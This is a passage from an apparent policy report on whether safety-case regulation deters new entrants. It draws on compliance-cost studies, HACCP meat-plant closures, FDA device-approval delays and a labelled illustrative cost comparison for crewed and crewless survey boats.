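Britain had more than 2,500 active authorisations of this kind in 2024, according to the CAA safety review that sUAS News cites. This is the baseline for judging the new system, but a later total would be hard to interpret because it would combine SORA operators with those using the CAA's ready-made risk assessments. If 100 firms gave up on long-distance flights and 100 photographers took their place, the total would stay the same.

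The total could also fall for reasons unrelated to price, such as weak demand for drone services or mergers between operators. A better test would follow new applicants at each SORA level and compare them with similar firms using the ready-made route, where charges rose much less.

Railway figures have the same gap. Entrants' market shares cover only companies that got a certificate and found customers, and the queue of 348 requests covers only companies that applied. The European Commission did find one high-speed operator that gave up trying to get its trains approved in another country because it expected to pay about €30 million, though that probably included modifying the trains. This is weak evidence about whether certificates deter small freight companies, because the operator was large enough to own high-speed trains and was deterred by the cost of vehicle approval.

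The CAA may be able to get closer to an answer, because registered operators can calculate their SORA level online for free and pay only when they apply. If the CAA keeps a record of these calculations, it could count the firms that stopped there and ask them why. It could also count those that withdrew between the two stages. Neither figure would include people who looked at the price list and never registered.

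## Whether compliance costs fall harder on small firms: evidence across industries

Railway and drone regulators know how many firms applied to them, but they know little about what those firms spent and even less about the firms that decided not to apply. Economists who study other kinds of regulation have better data, including decades of census returns from American factories and records of which American slaughterhouses opened and closed. These studies aren't about safety cases, but the slaughterhouse rules are similar because, since the late 1990s, they have required each plant to analyse its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them.

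Some studies measure whether small firms pay more to comply per employee or per unit of output. Others look at whether fewer firms enter or survive. Their results can differ because a rule that is more lenient toward existing small firms may still apply in full to new ones.

### Crain and Crain's cost per employee

The most widely quoted estimates come from a series of studies by Nicole and Mark Crain. In *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* (2023), written for the National Association of Manufacturers, they estimate that federal rules cost small American firms 20 per cent more per employee than large ones in 2022.

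| Type of federal rule | Cost per employee, fewer than 50 employees | Cost per employee, 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Economic (trade, credit, labour and product markets) | $5,600 | $8,500 |
| Environmental | $6,000 | $1,800 |
| Tax compliance | $1,900 | $1,000 |
| Workplace safety and homeland security | $1,200 | $800 |
| Total (rounded separately) | $14,700 | $12,200 |

Environmental rules account for the whole gap. Without them, the small firm would pay about $8,700 per employee and the large one about $10,300.

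Crain and Crain produced these figures by estimating a national total for each type of rule and dividing it among firms by formula, not by adding up what firms of each size had spent. For environmental rules, the formula used a statistical estimate that a firm with 1 per cent more employees spends 0.43 per cent less per employee on controlling pollution. A firm ten times as large would therefore spend about 63 per cent less per employee. They also surveyed 283 manufacturers, and the survey implied almost the same total for manufacturing as the formula did. This agreement supports the total more than the split by size, and all the respondents belonged to the association that paid for the study.

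Critics have mostly attacked the totals. An earlier version, *The Impact of Federal Regulatory Costs on Small Firms* (2010), from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, put the cost gap between the smallest and largest firms at 36 per cent. One of its two outside reviewers doubted that its main index measured the amount of regulation and warned that the total might count some costs twice. The other called the study "terrific" and made no further comments.

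The index scores countries on how good people think their regulation is. Crain and Crain treated a score of 2.5 as the least possible regulation and calculated how much richer the United States would be with that score. Aart Kraay, one of the economists who built the index, told them that it doesn't measure how strict rules are and that its scale has no fixed maximum. The Congressional Research Service calculated in *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations* (2011) that comparing the United States with Ireland, the highest-scoring country, would cut the estimated cost of economic regulation from $1,236 billion to about $448 billion. Crain and Crain maintained that they had used the index correctly.

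Accepting this criticism would make the burden on small firms look worse relative to large ones. The 2023 study still relies on international indexes for its economic figure, which is two thirds of the total, and Crain and Crain assign more of that cost per employee to large firms. If the figure were half as big, small firms would pay about 50 per cent more than large ones, rather than 20 per cent more.

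The more damaging objection concerns pollution. Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, reviewed the 2005 version and found it "deeply problematic". He noted that a 2001 study in the series had measured firm size by both employees and sales but reported only the result for employees, although the result for sales was in the opposite direction. Firms with more employees usually sell more too, so an estimate that ignores one of the two measures reveals little about what happens as a firm grows. If firms of all sizes spent the same per employee on pollution, the small firms in the table would pay about 13 per cent less in total than the large ones.

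### What factories spent on pollution

Becker, Pasurka and Shadbegian (2013), in *Do Environmental Regulations Disproportionately Affect Small Businesses?*, used 321,526 yearly reports of spending that individual plants gave the US Census Bureau, covering 1974 to 2005. For each report, they divided the cost of running pollution controls, including wages, materials and depreciation, by the value of the plant's output. They then compared plants of different sizes in the same industry, state and year.

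Twenty-two per cent of the reports gave spending as zero, including about half of those from plants with fewer than 50 employees. Some of these plants probably had no pollution to control, while others may not have filled in the form properly. Becker and colleagues therefore ran the analysis twice. Plants with at least 1,000 employees spent $1.91 more per $1,000 of output than plants with fewer than 50 when the zeros were taken as true, and $5.49 more when they were treated as unrecorded spending. Both figures leave out a few hundred reports with implausibly high spending.

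Becker and colleagues found that larger plants spent more on compliance, relative to their size, than smaller plants did. Plants belonging to firms with several sites also spent more than similar plants that were their firm's only site. The researchers concluded that lighter rules or lighter enforcement for small plants must outweigh any economies of scale in compliance.

The result is less reassuring for a small plant that cannot avoid the rules. In the full data on plants that reported some spending, one of the two versions of the analysis that Becker and colleagues preferred showed spending per dollar of output falling as plants got larger, while the other showed it falling at first and then rising. So part of the small plants' advantage came from being more likely to spend nothing, which an offshore operator cannot choose to do.

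Becker and colleagues also warn that their data cover existing plants. New plants often face stricter requirements, and the equipment needed to meet them may deter small plants from opening.

### Compliance work on the payroll

A newer approach measures compliance costs from the tasks employees do. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) scores 19,636 task descriptions from a government database of occupations by how closely each concerns regulation. It combines these scores with a government survey of jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was between 1.34 and 3.33 per cent, depending on how broadly the paper defines compliance.

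The share of wages spent on compliance rose with firm size up to about 500 employees and then fell. In the later journal version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share was 47 per cent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. The largest firms' share was therefore about 25 per cent higher than the smallest firms'.

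Trebbi and colleagues found two reasons why compliance costs vary with firm size. Many American rules exempt small firms, so firms have to comply with more rules as they grow. Very large firms can comply more cheaply by giving the work to specialists. Differences in how strictly agencies enforced the rules did not seem to matter much.

The method does not count anything a firm buys from outside, so a company that paid a consultant to write its entire safety case might appear to have spent almost nothing. Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers made up only 3 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 9 per cent in manufacturing. In Crain and Crain's survey of manufacturers, 68 per cent of large firms had used advisers, compared with 50 per cent of small ones. Neither set of figures covers a new firm writing its first application, when it probably needs the most help.

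Trebbi and colleagues studied firms already in business and did not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which is the larger gap for the question of entry. They also left out structures such as reinforced walls, which accounted for much of the spending in the North Sea.

### Fewer plants and higher entry costs

Peter Pashigian's 1984 study was an early attempt to measure how environmental regulation affects market structure. According to Becker and colleagues, it compared 319 American manufacturing industries between 1972 and 1977, when many federal environmental rules were new. Regulation was associated with larger plants and fewer plants per industry, and Pashigian concluded that small plants were finding it harder to survive.

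David Evans criticised Pashigian in 1986, partly for relying on industry averages. Evans used spending figures for three sizes of plant and found that pollution costs per employee rose with plant size in 375 of 403 industries. This doesn't necessarily refute Pashigian, because rules that make it expensive to open a new plant can leave an industry with fewer plants even if its small ones spend less per employee.

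A 2000 study of 170 industries by Thomas Dean and colleagues, also summarised by Becker and colleagues, found fewer start-ups with under 100 employees in industries with high pollution control costs. But the industries that spend most on pollution control, such as oil refining, chemicals and metals, also need expensive plant, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of high capital costs.

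Cement gives a cleaner test because it is a single industry with a known change in the law. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) studies American producers of Portland cement, the ordinary kind, before and after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Nobody publishes the cost of entering the industry, so Ryan inferred it from firms' behaviour. He first estimated how firms decide to enter, expand and leave under different market conditions, then looked for the costs that would make those decisions profitable. If firms stay out of markets they used to enter, the estimated cost of entry rises.

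Ryan found that the amendments significantly raised the sunk cost of entry. Buyers and producers of cement lost between $810 million and $3.2 billion as a result, not counting any benefit from cleaner air. An ordinary cost estimate, which adds up what existing plants spend on compliance, would leave out the harm to consumers. It would also show a loss for incumbents, who actually gained, because it would count their compliance costs but not their benefit from facing fewer competitors.

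This is the best evidence that a rule can work the way critics say safety cases do, and it fits the free-entry model closely. But it depends on Ryan's assumption that cement firms look ahead and consider their rivals' likely moves. If firms stayed out for a reason the model omits, the estimated entry cost could be too high.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and shows what can happen in markets where entry costs little. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that the law led about a third of the apps to leave, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson and colleagues) examined firms that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics.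 A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They tended to drop smaller suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17 per cent.

The overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. The GDPR also restricts what a firm may do with personal data, so some apps probably disappeared because they could no longer make money from that data, rather than because of the cost of proving compliance.

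A 2023 paper by Shikhar Singla that tried to cover the whole American economy found much smaller effects. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Disproportionate Burden of Federal Regulation on Small Businesses*, the paper found that a doubling of regulatory costs shrank small firms by 1.4 to 1.6 per cent, measured by their establishments, employees and wages, while large firms grew by 1.2 to 1.9 per cent. The institute campaigns for deregulation and presents this as serious harm to competition. The direction fits Ryan's result, but a shift of less than 2 per cent is small for a doubling of costs.

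### Meat plants that write their own hazard plans

In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) required every meat and poultry plant under federal inspection to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Under this system, the plant works out where its products could become dangerous, decides how to control each hazard, and keeps records to show that the controls are working. A plant that cooks sausages, for example, has to set a cooking temperature and time, have evidence that they kill bacteria, and monitor the cooking. As with a safety case, the firm has to do the analysis and defend it. The rule also prescribed some measures directly, including written cleaning procedures and tests for the bacterium *E. coli*.

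In *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, Ollinger, Moore and Chandran (2004) surveyed the plants for the department's economic research service and estimated that the industry had spent $570 million on long-term investments to comply and was spending another $380 million a year. The regulator had forecast far lower costs, largely because it had concentrated on planning, record-keeping and testing and allowed little for equipment.

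Writing the plan was a small part of the average plant's costs. Cattle slaughter plants spent about $6,800 on planning and $281,500 on buildings and equipment, so the plan was 2.4 per cent of the long-term cost. In the North Sea, preparing safety cases took 14 per cent of what firms spent. The plants' planning cost also stayed between $6,800 and $8,700 in all five branches of the industry, as one would expect of a fixed compliance cost, even though equipment cost more than twice as much in some branches as in others.

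The figure for planning may be too low because Ollinger and colleagues valued each day of work reported in the survey at the industry's average wage, and an owner's or food scientist's time would cost more.

### Cost per pound of meat

Small plants paid much more per pound of meat produced. The table compares the smallest fifth of plants with the largest fifth, with both kinds of cost in cents per pound. The long-term costs are one-off, and the running costs recur every year.

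| Type of plant | Long-term cost, smallest | Long-term cost, largest | Yearly running cost, smallest | Yearly running cost, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 5.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Hog slaughter | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Poultry slaughter | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 7.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Spreading long-term costs over ten years at 8 per cent interest gives a total of about 3.1 cents a pound for the smallest cattle plants and 0.9 cents for the largest. That 2.2-cent gap could matter a great deal in a business with thin margins.

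The written plan may have been most of the long-term cost for the very smallest plants, even though it was a tiny expense for the industry as a whole. A cattle plant that produced 200,000 pounds of meat a year and spent the average $6,800 on its plan would have paid 3.4 cents a pound. The average cattle plant in the survey, which seems to have produced 64 million pounds, would have paid about a hundredth of a cent a pound.

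Not all of this was due to the rule. Plants that already had a similar system generally paid less to comply, as one would expect if they had done some of the work voluntarily. Among small processors of cooked meat, those with an earlier system had long-term costs of 2.0 cents a pound, against 5.8 cents for the others.

The burden on a plant depends on whether it can raise its prices, as well as on its size. Ollinger and colleagues expected medium-sized plants to face the most pressure. They argue that the giant plants set the price of ordinary beef and pork, and those plants' costs rose by a fraction of a cent. A medium-sized plant selling the same cuts could not charge more to cover its own higher costs. A very small plant with an unusual product and only small competitors might be able to pass on the whole amount.

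Making a wider range of products also raised compliance costs, because each product needed its own food-safety plan. *The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) found that the rule favoured large, specialised plants over small, diversified ones. An offshore operator likewise needs a separate safety case for each platform, but a butcher making twenty kinds of sausage has far less revenue to cover the cost of its plans.

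### What small plants did about it

*The Real Economic Effects of a Major Food Safety Regulation* (Muth, 2002) describes 27 interviews with plant managers, inspectors, trade associations and university food scientists. Large plants had bought steam pasteurisers, changed their layouts and hired quality-control staff. Managers of large processing plants estimated the extra work at about 35,000 hours a year, or 2 per cent of their labour. Small plants typically added an hour or two a day to the duties of someone already working there, often the owner.

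For a plant with eight people working eight-hour days, one hour is 1.6 per cent of the day's labour and two hours is 3.1 per cent. By that measure, the smallest plants were not doing much more compliance work for their size than the largest. This seems to be partly because they read the rule as requiring less.

The small plants lacked expertise. Some could not prove that their temperatures and cooking times were safe for every product. Many stopped making seasonal, speciality or ethnic products instead of writing separate plans for them, and others gave up ground meat or ready-to-eat food to avoid the most dangerous bacteria. These plants stayed open, so a count of closures would not include these losses.

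The rule may also have helped some small plants. Fast-food chains and other large buyers had already demanded HACCP from their suppliers. Muth suggests that once every plant had to use it, every plant might be able to sell to them.

### Closures and openings

In *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, Muth, Karns and two colleagues (2002) also counted the slaughter plants that opened and closed, comparing the years before the rule with the years when plants were adopting it. The department gave small plants longer to prepare. Plants with more than 500 employees had to have HACCP by January 1998, those with 10 to 500 by January 1999, and very small ones by January 2000.

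| Size of slaughter plant | Opened, 1993–1996 | Opened, 1996–2000 | Closed, 1993–1996 | Closed, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small (under 10 employees or $2.5 million in sales) | 7.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% | 19.9% |
| Small (10 to 500 employees) | 6.6% | 6.4% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Large (over 500 employees) | 11.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| All | 7.7% | 10.3% | 13.1% | 17.8% |

Many more plants closed in the second period, but it ran until early 2000 and was longer than the first. If the second period lasted four years and the first three, plants closed at about 4.4 per cent a year in both. The rate for very small plants rose from 4.2 to 5.0 per cent a year, while the rate for small plants fell.

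On the same assumption, roughly 20 more of the 609 very small plants closed than would have at the earlier rate, and roughly 15 more very small plants opened. A shorter second period would raise both numbers. Some apparent closures may have been plants that switched to inspection by their state government, and some apparent openings may have been plants that switched the other way.

Seventy-nine very small slaughter plants opened when their owners knew they would soon need a hazard plan, which weakens the claim that these plans keep newcomers out. Muth and colleagues think the strong economy of the late 1990s was the likely reason, and more might have opened without the rule. But a strong economy should also have kept struggling plants open, so the rule may have caused more closures than the raw figures indicate.

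Muth and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of size from that of age, location, wages and local competition. They estimated that very small plants were 35 percentage points more likely to close than large ones, and small plants 55 points more likely. These estimates are imprecise. Only one of the 64 large plants closed, and the difference between small and very small plants could easily be due to chance. Small plants had also closed far more often than large ones before the rule existed, so the gap alone is weak evidence of HACCP's effect.

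A later paper dealt with that by comparing periods within one model. Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the pathogen reduction and hazard analysis and critical control points regulation*, found that small and very small meat plants were more likely to close while the rule was coming in than before it, and less likely to close afterwards. One explanation is that the rule hastened the closure of weak plants that would have failed within a few years anyway. For small poultry plants, the likelihood of closing changed little during the introduction and possibly rose later. The rule applied to every federally inspected plant, so the study had no unregulated group for comparison.

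None of this evidence measures the effect on entry. Muth and colleagues explain that they would have needed data on firms that considered opening a plant and decided not to.

### How far the results apply to safety cases

No published economic study appears to isolate the effect of a safety case regime on entry. Results from other industries can only suggest where an effect is likely, and some apply much better than others.

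The studies that found lower compliance costs for small firms are the least applicable to safety cases. Small factories in Becker's study could often report no spending, and many of the small firms that Trebbi and colleagues studied were exempt from rules that covered larger ones. A safety case regime usually has no such exemption, because a small operator can cause a large accident. Trebbi and colleagues also found a fairly modest advantage for very large firms, which can employ specialists, and this part of their result should apply to safety cases.

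Crain and Crain's estimates provide little evidence for or against the claim that safety case costs fall harder on small firms. The estimated cost gap between small and large firms depends on a disputed formula for pollution costs, which has no obvious connection with the cost of arguing that an offshore platform or a nuclear reactor is safe.

Ryan's finding should apply where a few firms share a market and entry is expensive and irreversible. That describes nuclear reactors better than North Sea oil, whose price depends on the world market. The finding also suggests that a survey of existing duty holders, like the two HSE commissioned offshore, could miss the main effect on competition. The GDPR results are more relevant to drone services and software, where starting up is cheap and a compliance bill can exceed all the other costs of entry. But the fall in new apps is too large to use as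 a forecast for safety cases, because part of it came from GDPR's limits on using data.

The meat plants are the best guide to how the cost of a written hazard argument varies with size, but a poor guide to how high it is in other industries. A meat plant's plan cost about $7,000, while an average North Sea safety case in the 1990s cost more than £500,000. Existing meat plants could also keep selling while they prepared, and the smallest had three and a half years. A new reactor company can't earn anything until it is approved, so the effect on reactor companies could be larger than the modest effect on slaughterhouses.

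The European Union extended safety cases to offshore oil and gas in all its waters after 2013, which may allow a direct test. Britain already had them and changed little, while some other countries had to introduce them. If safety cases deter entrants, the number of new operators should have fallen further in those countries than in Britain, after allowing for the oil price and the licences on offer. But few firms enter any of these waters in a typical year, so a real effect could be hard to tell from chance.

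## Whether goal-based or prescriptive rules are harder on newcomers

If Britain abolished safety cases for oil platforms, it would presumably replace them with more detailed rules, which new firms would also have to pay to meet. The American pollution rules that Ryan studied made it more expensive to enter the cement industry, and they did not require safety cases. So critics need to show that safety cases are harder on newcomers than the rules that would replace them.

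### A list to follow or a case to make

A prescriptive rule might require a ship's guardrail to stand at least 1,000 millimetres above the deck. A goal-based rule would require the owner to control the risk of someone falling overboard, and to show that the chosen precautions are good enough. Payne, Pearson and Stehr use this example in *Is Regulation really the barrier?* to compare commercial shipping, where most rules are prescriptive, with Britain's Ministry of Defence, which has judged the safety of its ships by risk assessment since 1996.

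Under a prescriptive rule, a new firm with an ordinary boat can check the guardrail with a tape measure before buying the boat, and an incumbent with fifty ships can't measure a rail much more cheaply. Under a goal-based rule, the same firm has more to do. A consultant writes in NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation* that regulators who set goals want to see a firm's reasoning and evidence, and are no longer satisfied with proof that it has ticked every box.

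Prescriptive rules become a problem when a boat has no crew, because they still require a rail even though nobody can fall off. Maritime regulators can grant exemptions or accept an equivalent measure, but Payne and colleagues explain that these procedures exist for minor departures from the rules. To use them, a firm first has to work out which hazard each rule is meant to control, and this often isn't written in the rules. The firm therefore ends up making a safety argument, as it would under goal-based rules, to a regulator with little practice in judging one.

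Goal-based rules should suit a newcomer with a novel design better than prescriptive ones, and *Innovation versus Regulation*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, argues that they help innovation. But it concedes that they don't always do so in British nuclear regulation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects "proven" designs and materials, so designers often return to existing codes. For example, a reactor that runs very hot needs a vessel that won't slowly deform, and the best steel for it may not be in the American engineering code that designers normally follow. A designer who wants to use that steel has to pay for research to convince the regulator, which may be prohibitively expensive.

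### When firms should write their own plans

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sets out when it makes sense for a government to leave the planning to firms, and distinguishes three kinds of rule. A technology-based rule is a prescriptive one, like the guardrail rule. A performance-based rule sets a result that an inspector can measure, such as the amount of a chemical in a factory's air. A management-based rule requires the firm to study its own hazards and plan how to control them. One of the paper's examples is the hazard plans of American meat plants. Safety case regimes work in much the same way, though a regulator must usually accept the plan.

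Coglianese and Lazer recommend a performance-based rule if the government can measure the result cheaply. A technology-based rule can work well if firms resemble each other and their technology changes little. The argument for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds, as with offshore platforms, which differ from one another and most of which will never have a major accident for the regulator to count.

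A newcomer with a new design makes an industry less uniform, so a prescriptive list of requirements that suits every existing firm may not suit the newcomer. A regulator that looks only at existing firms might reasonably overlook this problem. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such a list can also remove the incentive to look for cheaper technology. An entrant whose only advantage is its technology would then have no reason to enter.

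Letting firms plan for themselves creates a different problem, because a firm may prefer not to know about a hazard. Coglianese and Lazer give the example of a firm whose planning has a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it. Planning is worthwhile if it costs less than $100,000. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the plan reveals a danger that the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The firm then loses $100,000 on average, plus the cost of the plan, so it has a financial reason not to plan.

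Coglianese and Lazer therefore think that the government will usually have to require both the plan and its implementation, and be able to judge both. That takes skilled inspectors, but they cite a 2002 report by Congress's auditors which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate hazard plans.

If the duty only requires "appropriate" precautions, inspectors may enforce it arbitrarily, and some may interpret it in favour of the firms they oversee. Newcomers would be most at risk, because they haven't had time to build a relationship with inspectors. But if the government makes the duty very specific, firms lose the freedom that justified it. Coglianese and Lazer leave regulators to find the right level of detail for each industry.

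### Not knowing what the regulator will accept

In June 2026 the Hazards Forum held a meeting of about 30 senior people from Britain's major hazard industries and their regulators to discuss whether the nuclear taskforce's criticisms applied more widely. Its account of the meeting, *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, reports that different inspectors assessing the same installation at different times reach different conclusions. Operators who ask what the law requires are sometimes told that only a court can decide. Many firms now take "as low as reasonably practicable" to mean as low as the regulator will permit.

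Doing more than the law requires can make sense if it avoids a delay in approval. Suppose an unnecessary safety system costs £200,000, and a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that leaving it out will delay approval by six months, at a cost of £500,000 a month. The expected cost of leaving it out is £300,000, so the firm installs it. A newcomer whose only installation is waiting for approval has even more reason to install it.

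The Hazards Forum's account summarises a discussion and doesn't record how often inspectors disagree. The participants were senior figures in established industries, and none argued for less regulation. But their complaint closely matches what reactor vendors told Radov and colleagues about ONR a decade earlier. The participants suggested standard methods of assessment, so that the regulator wouldn't have to learn a new one for each case, and a single line of justification for risks that are already very low.

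Payne and colleagues describe the same difficulty in defence. After 28 years of risk assessment, the Ministry of Defence still needs guidance, accredited training and expert panels to keep its judgements consistent. Commercial confidentiality and military secrecy also keep most successful applications out of public view, so a newcomer can't easily find out "what good looks like".

Even so, Payne and colleagues think commercial shipping should learn from the defence approach. They propose that regulators state the goal of each rule and treat the existing detailed requirement as one accepted way of meeting it. Owners could still comply by measuring the guardrail, but those with unusual boats could argue that a different design meets the goal. Britain's offshore regime already works partly this way through its approved code of practice.

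Payne and Pearson work for a safety consultancy, and Risktec and NCC Group also sell safety advice. All of them would probably gain business from goal-based rules, which is a reason to take their concessions about cost and inconsistency seriously.

### The first medical device of its kind

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured what uncertainty of this kind costs the first firm. In the United States, the maker of a high-risk medical device, such as a pacemaker or an artificial heart valve, needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The firm must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, but the law accepts several types of clinical trial as evidence. As with a safety case, the firm often has to work out for itself what will satisfy the regulator.

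A wrong guess about what a regulator will require can be expensive. Stern recounts the case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts and believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

Stern studied 847 devices whose makers applied for FDA approval between 1977 and 2007. The devices fell into 249 product codes, the narrow categories the FDA uses to sort devices. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer under review than the next one submitted after the first was approved. Later devices had no clear advantage over the second, so the delay fell almost entirely on the first.

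The pattern was reversed among 693 new drugs, with each place further back in the order of applications for a type of drug adding about 2 per cent to the wait. Drug companies also have to prove safety and effectiveness to the FDA, but they normally run three standard phases of trials and know what the application must contain. This suggests that having to supply proof doesn't necessarily put the first firm at a disadvantage, though drugs and devices differ in other ways.

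Stern used heart devices to test whether the delay arose because FDA reviewers needed time to understand new technology. These devices included implanted defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. The FDA approved the first implanted defibrillator in 1984 and later created new product codes for modified versions, such as those with two electrodes in the heart. If unfamiliar technology caused the delay, the first device in a later code should not have been delayed.

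In eight families of heart devices, being first in a product code added 5.3 to 7.2 months, even after Stern controlled for whether the whole family was new. Being first in the family had no statistically significant effect. Stern concludes that novelty matters little, but the estimate for novelty comes from fewer than 200 devices and is too imprecise to rule out that it also adds several months.

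### What published guidance changed

The FDA sometimes publishes guidance on what an application for a particular type of device should contain and how it will judge the evidence. Stern compared approval times for four types of heart device before and after the FDA published such guidance.

| Type of device | Average months to approval before guidance | After guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
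| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 | 8.8 | −43% |
| Other stents | 13.5 | 8.0 | −41% |
| Heart valves | 11.8 | 9.0 | −24% |
| Catheters that destroy faulty heart tissue | 14.3 | 9.4 | −34% |

These are simple averages. Stern puts the overall reduction at 6.1 months, or about 40 per cent. Reviewers' growing experience might explain the drop instead, but approvals in the main study did not keep getting faster after the first device, so experience alone probably wouldn't have produced such a large one. However, the sample is small, with only 15 of the 64 approvals coming after the guidance, and any slow application still under review would be missing from the data.

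The guidance also came too late for the first makers of drug-coated stents. Five had applied, and four had won approval, before the FDA published its criteria in 2008. The first firm pays to find out what the regulator wants, and its competitors then learn it for free.

Stern estimates that the pioneer's delay costs investors about $6.7 million in returns they could have earned elsewhere, or roughly 7 per cent of the $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. But the pioneer also had the market to itself for an average of 3.8 years, so going first may still be the better choice for a firm that can afford the wait.

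### Small firms and going first

Heart device makers that were short of money seem to have avoided going first. Their share of pioneers was 25 to 52 per cent lower than their share of followers, depending on how Stern defined being short of money. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers. Approval may not be the only reason, since the first firm might also have to persuade doctors and hospitals to try an unfamiliar product.

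According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, which reports on a 2015 draft, small firms made up 6.9 to 17.2 per cent of pioneers in devices and 36.4 to 54.5 per cent in drugs. This difference is consistent with small firms going first more readily when they know what evidence to provide, but the two industries also differ in how firms raise money and protect inventions.

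Requiring less proof can greatly increase entry. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers studied American medical devices that the government moved to a lighter form of regulation. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device rose by 600 per cent, and existing device firms' entry into those products rose fivefold. Other devices moved to the lightest class, where most can be sold without prior review but general rules, such as those on labelling, still apply. For these devices, the number of new entrants rose by 72 per cent and incumbents' entry didn't change. In both cases newcomers responded more strongly than incumbents. This evidence concerns how much proof a regulator demands, though, and a long prescriptive list could be as heavy a burden as a safety case.

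Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue that unclear rules discourage innovation more consistently than regulation itself does, especially in smaller firms. Their evidence includes Stern's result and a similar one from nanomedicine, where *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* found that uncertainty over the FDA's approach slowed progress from research to practical applications, particularly on emerging topics.

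The evidence is mixed. *Waiting or Acting* found that polluting firms in the United States responded to uncertainty about environmental rules by doing more research on green technology. But those firms were already in business and could presumably keep selling while they waited for the rules to settle, which a newcomer can't do if it needs approval before its first sale.

### A crewed boat and a crewless one

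Suppose two new firms each want to survey the seabed with a single boat, one crewed and one uncrewed. Waiting for approval costs each firm £50,000 a month. The prescriptive rules require a guardrail, life rafts and a master on board. Under the goal-based rules, the firm with the crewed boat buys the same equipment and writes a safety case based on it.

The firm with crewless vessels can cover the risk of falling overboard in one sentence of its safety case, but it needs sea trials to prove that its software avoids collisions. In this example, which uses invented figures, it also faces a 20 per cent chance that the regulator will want a second round of trials, costing £300,000 and taking six months.

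| Cost of approval (£ thousand) | Crewed, prescriptive | Crewed, goal-based | Crewless, prescriptive | Crewless, goal-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and paperwork | 20 | 100 | – | 600 |
| Waiting | 100 (2 months) | 200 (4 months) | – | 600 (12 months) |
| Expected cost of a second round | 0 | 0 | – | 120 |
| Total | 120 | 300 | Not permitted | 1,320 |

The crewed firm pays £180,000 more under the goal-based rules than under the prescriptive ones, and it doesn't use the freedom that the goal-based rules offer. The crewless firm can't operate under the prescriptive rules without an exemption. Under the goal-based rules, its approval costs £1.02 million more than the crewed firm's, but if it saves £400,000 a year in wages, it recovers the difference in about two and a half years.

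The expected cost understates the danger to a small firm. The crewless firm will spend £1.2 million if the first trials satisfy the regulator and £1.8 million if they don't. If it has £1.5 million and can't raise more, it has a 20 per cent chance of running out of money before it is allowed to start.

Guidance would help both firms. If the regulator announced that it would accept a one-metre guardrail and standard life rafts, the crewed firm's costs would fall most of the way back to £120,000. Once the first crewless boat had been through the process, the regulator could also publish the collision trials it accepts. NCC Group's consultant suggests also publishing parts of the safety argument, to which each firm would add its own evidence. If guidance cut the wait by 40 per cent, as it did for the heart devices Stern studied, and removed the risk of a second round, the next crewless firm would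 pay £960,000, which is £360,000 less than the first.

Prescriptive rules favour a newcomer that uses the same technology as the incumbents and has little money to spare. Goal-based rules favour a newcomer with a new design and enough money to show that it is safe, and they favour a firm that copies that design even more. A firm with a new design and little money does badly under both, because prescriptive rules may exclude its design and paying for a safety case may bankrupt it.

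A safety case probably costs an oil company with a standard platform more than prescriptive rules would, though the code of practice reduces the difference. A start-up with a molten-salt reactor would probably be worse off under prescriptive rules written for water-cooled reactors than under a safety case, even counting the cost of all the evidence a safety case requires.

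## Whether established firms have wanted safety case regimes

British oil companies welcomed safety cases in 1990 and still support them, although detailed rules would probably cost many of them less. Critics explain this support with their fifth claim, that established firms accept the cost because it keeps competitors out. But large oil companies and their trade associations opposed safety cases in the United States. At least one of those companies was running British platforms under safety cases at the time.

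### Why a firm might want a rule that costs it money

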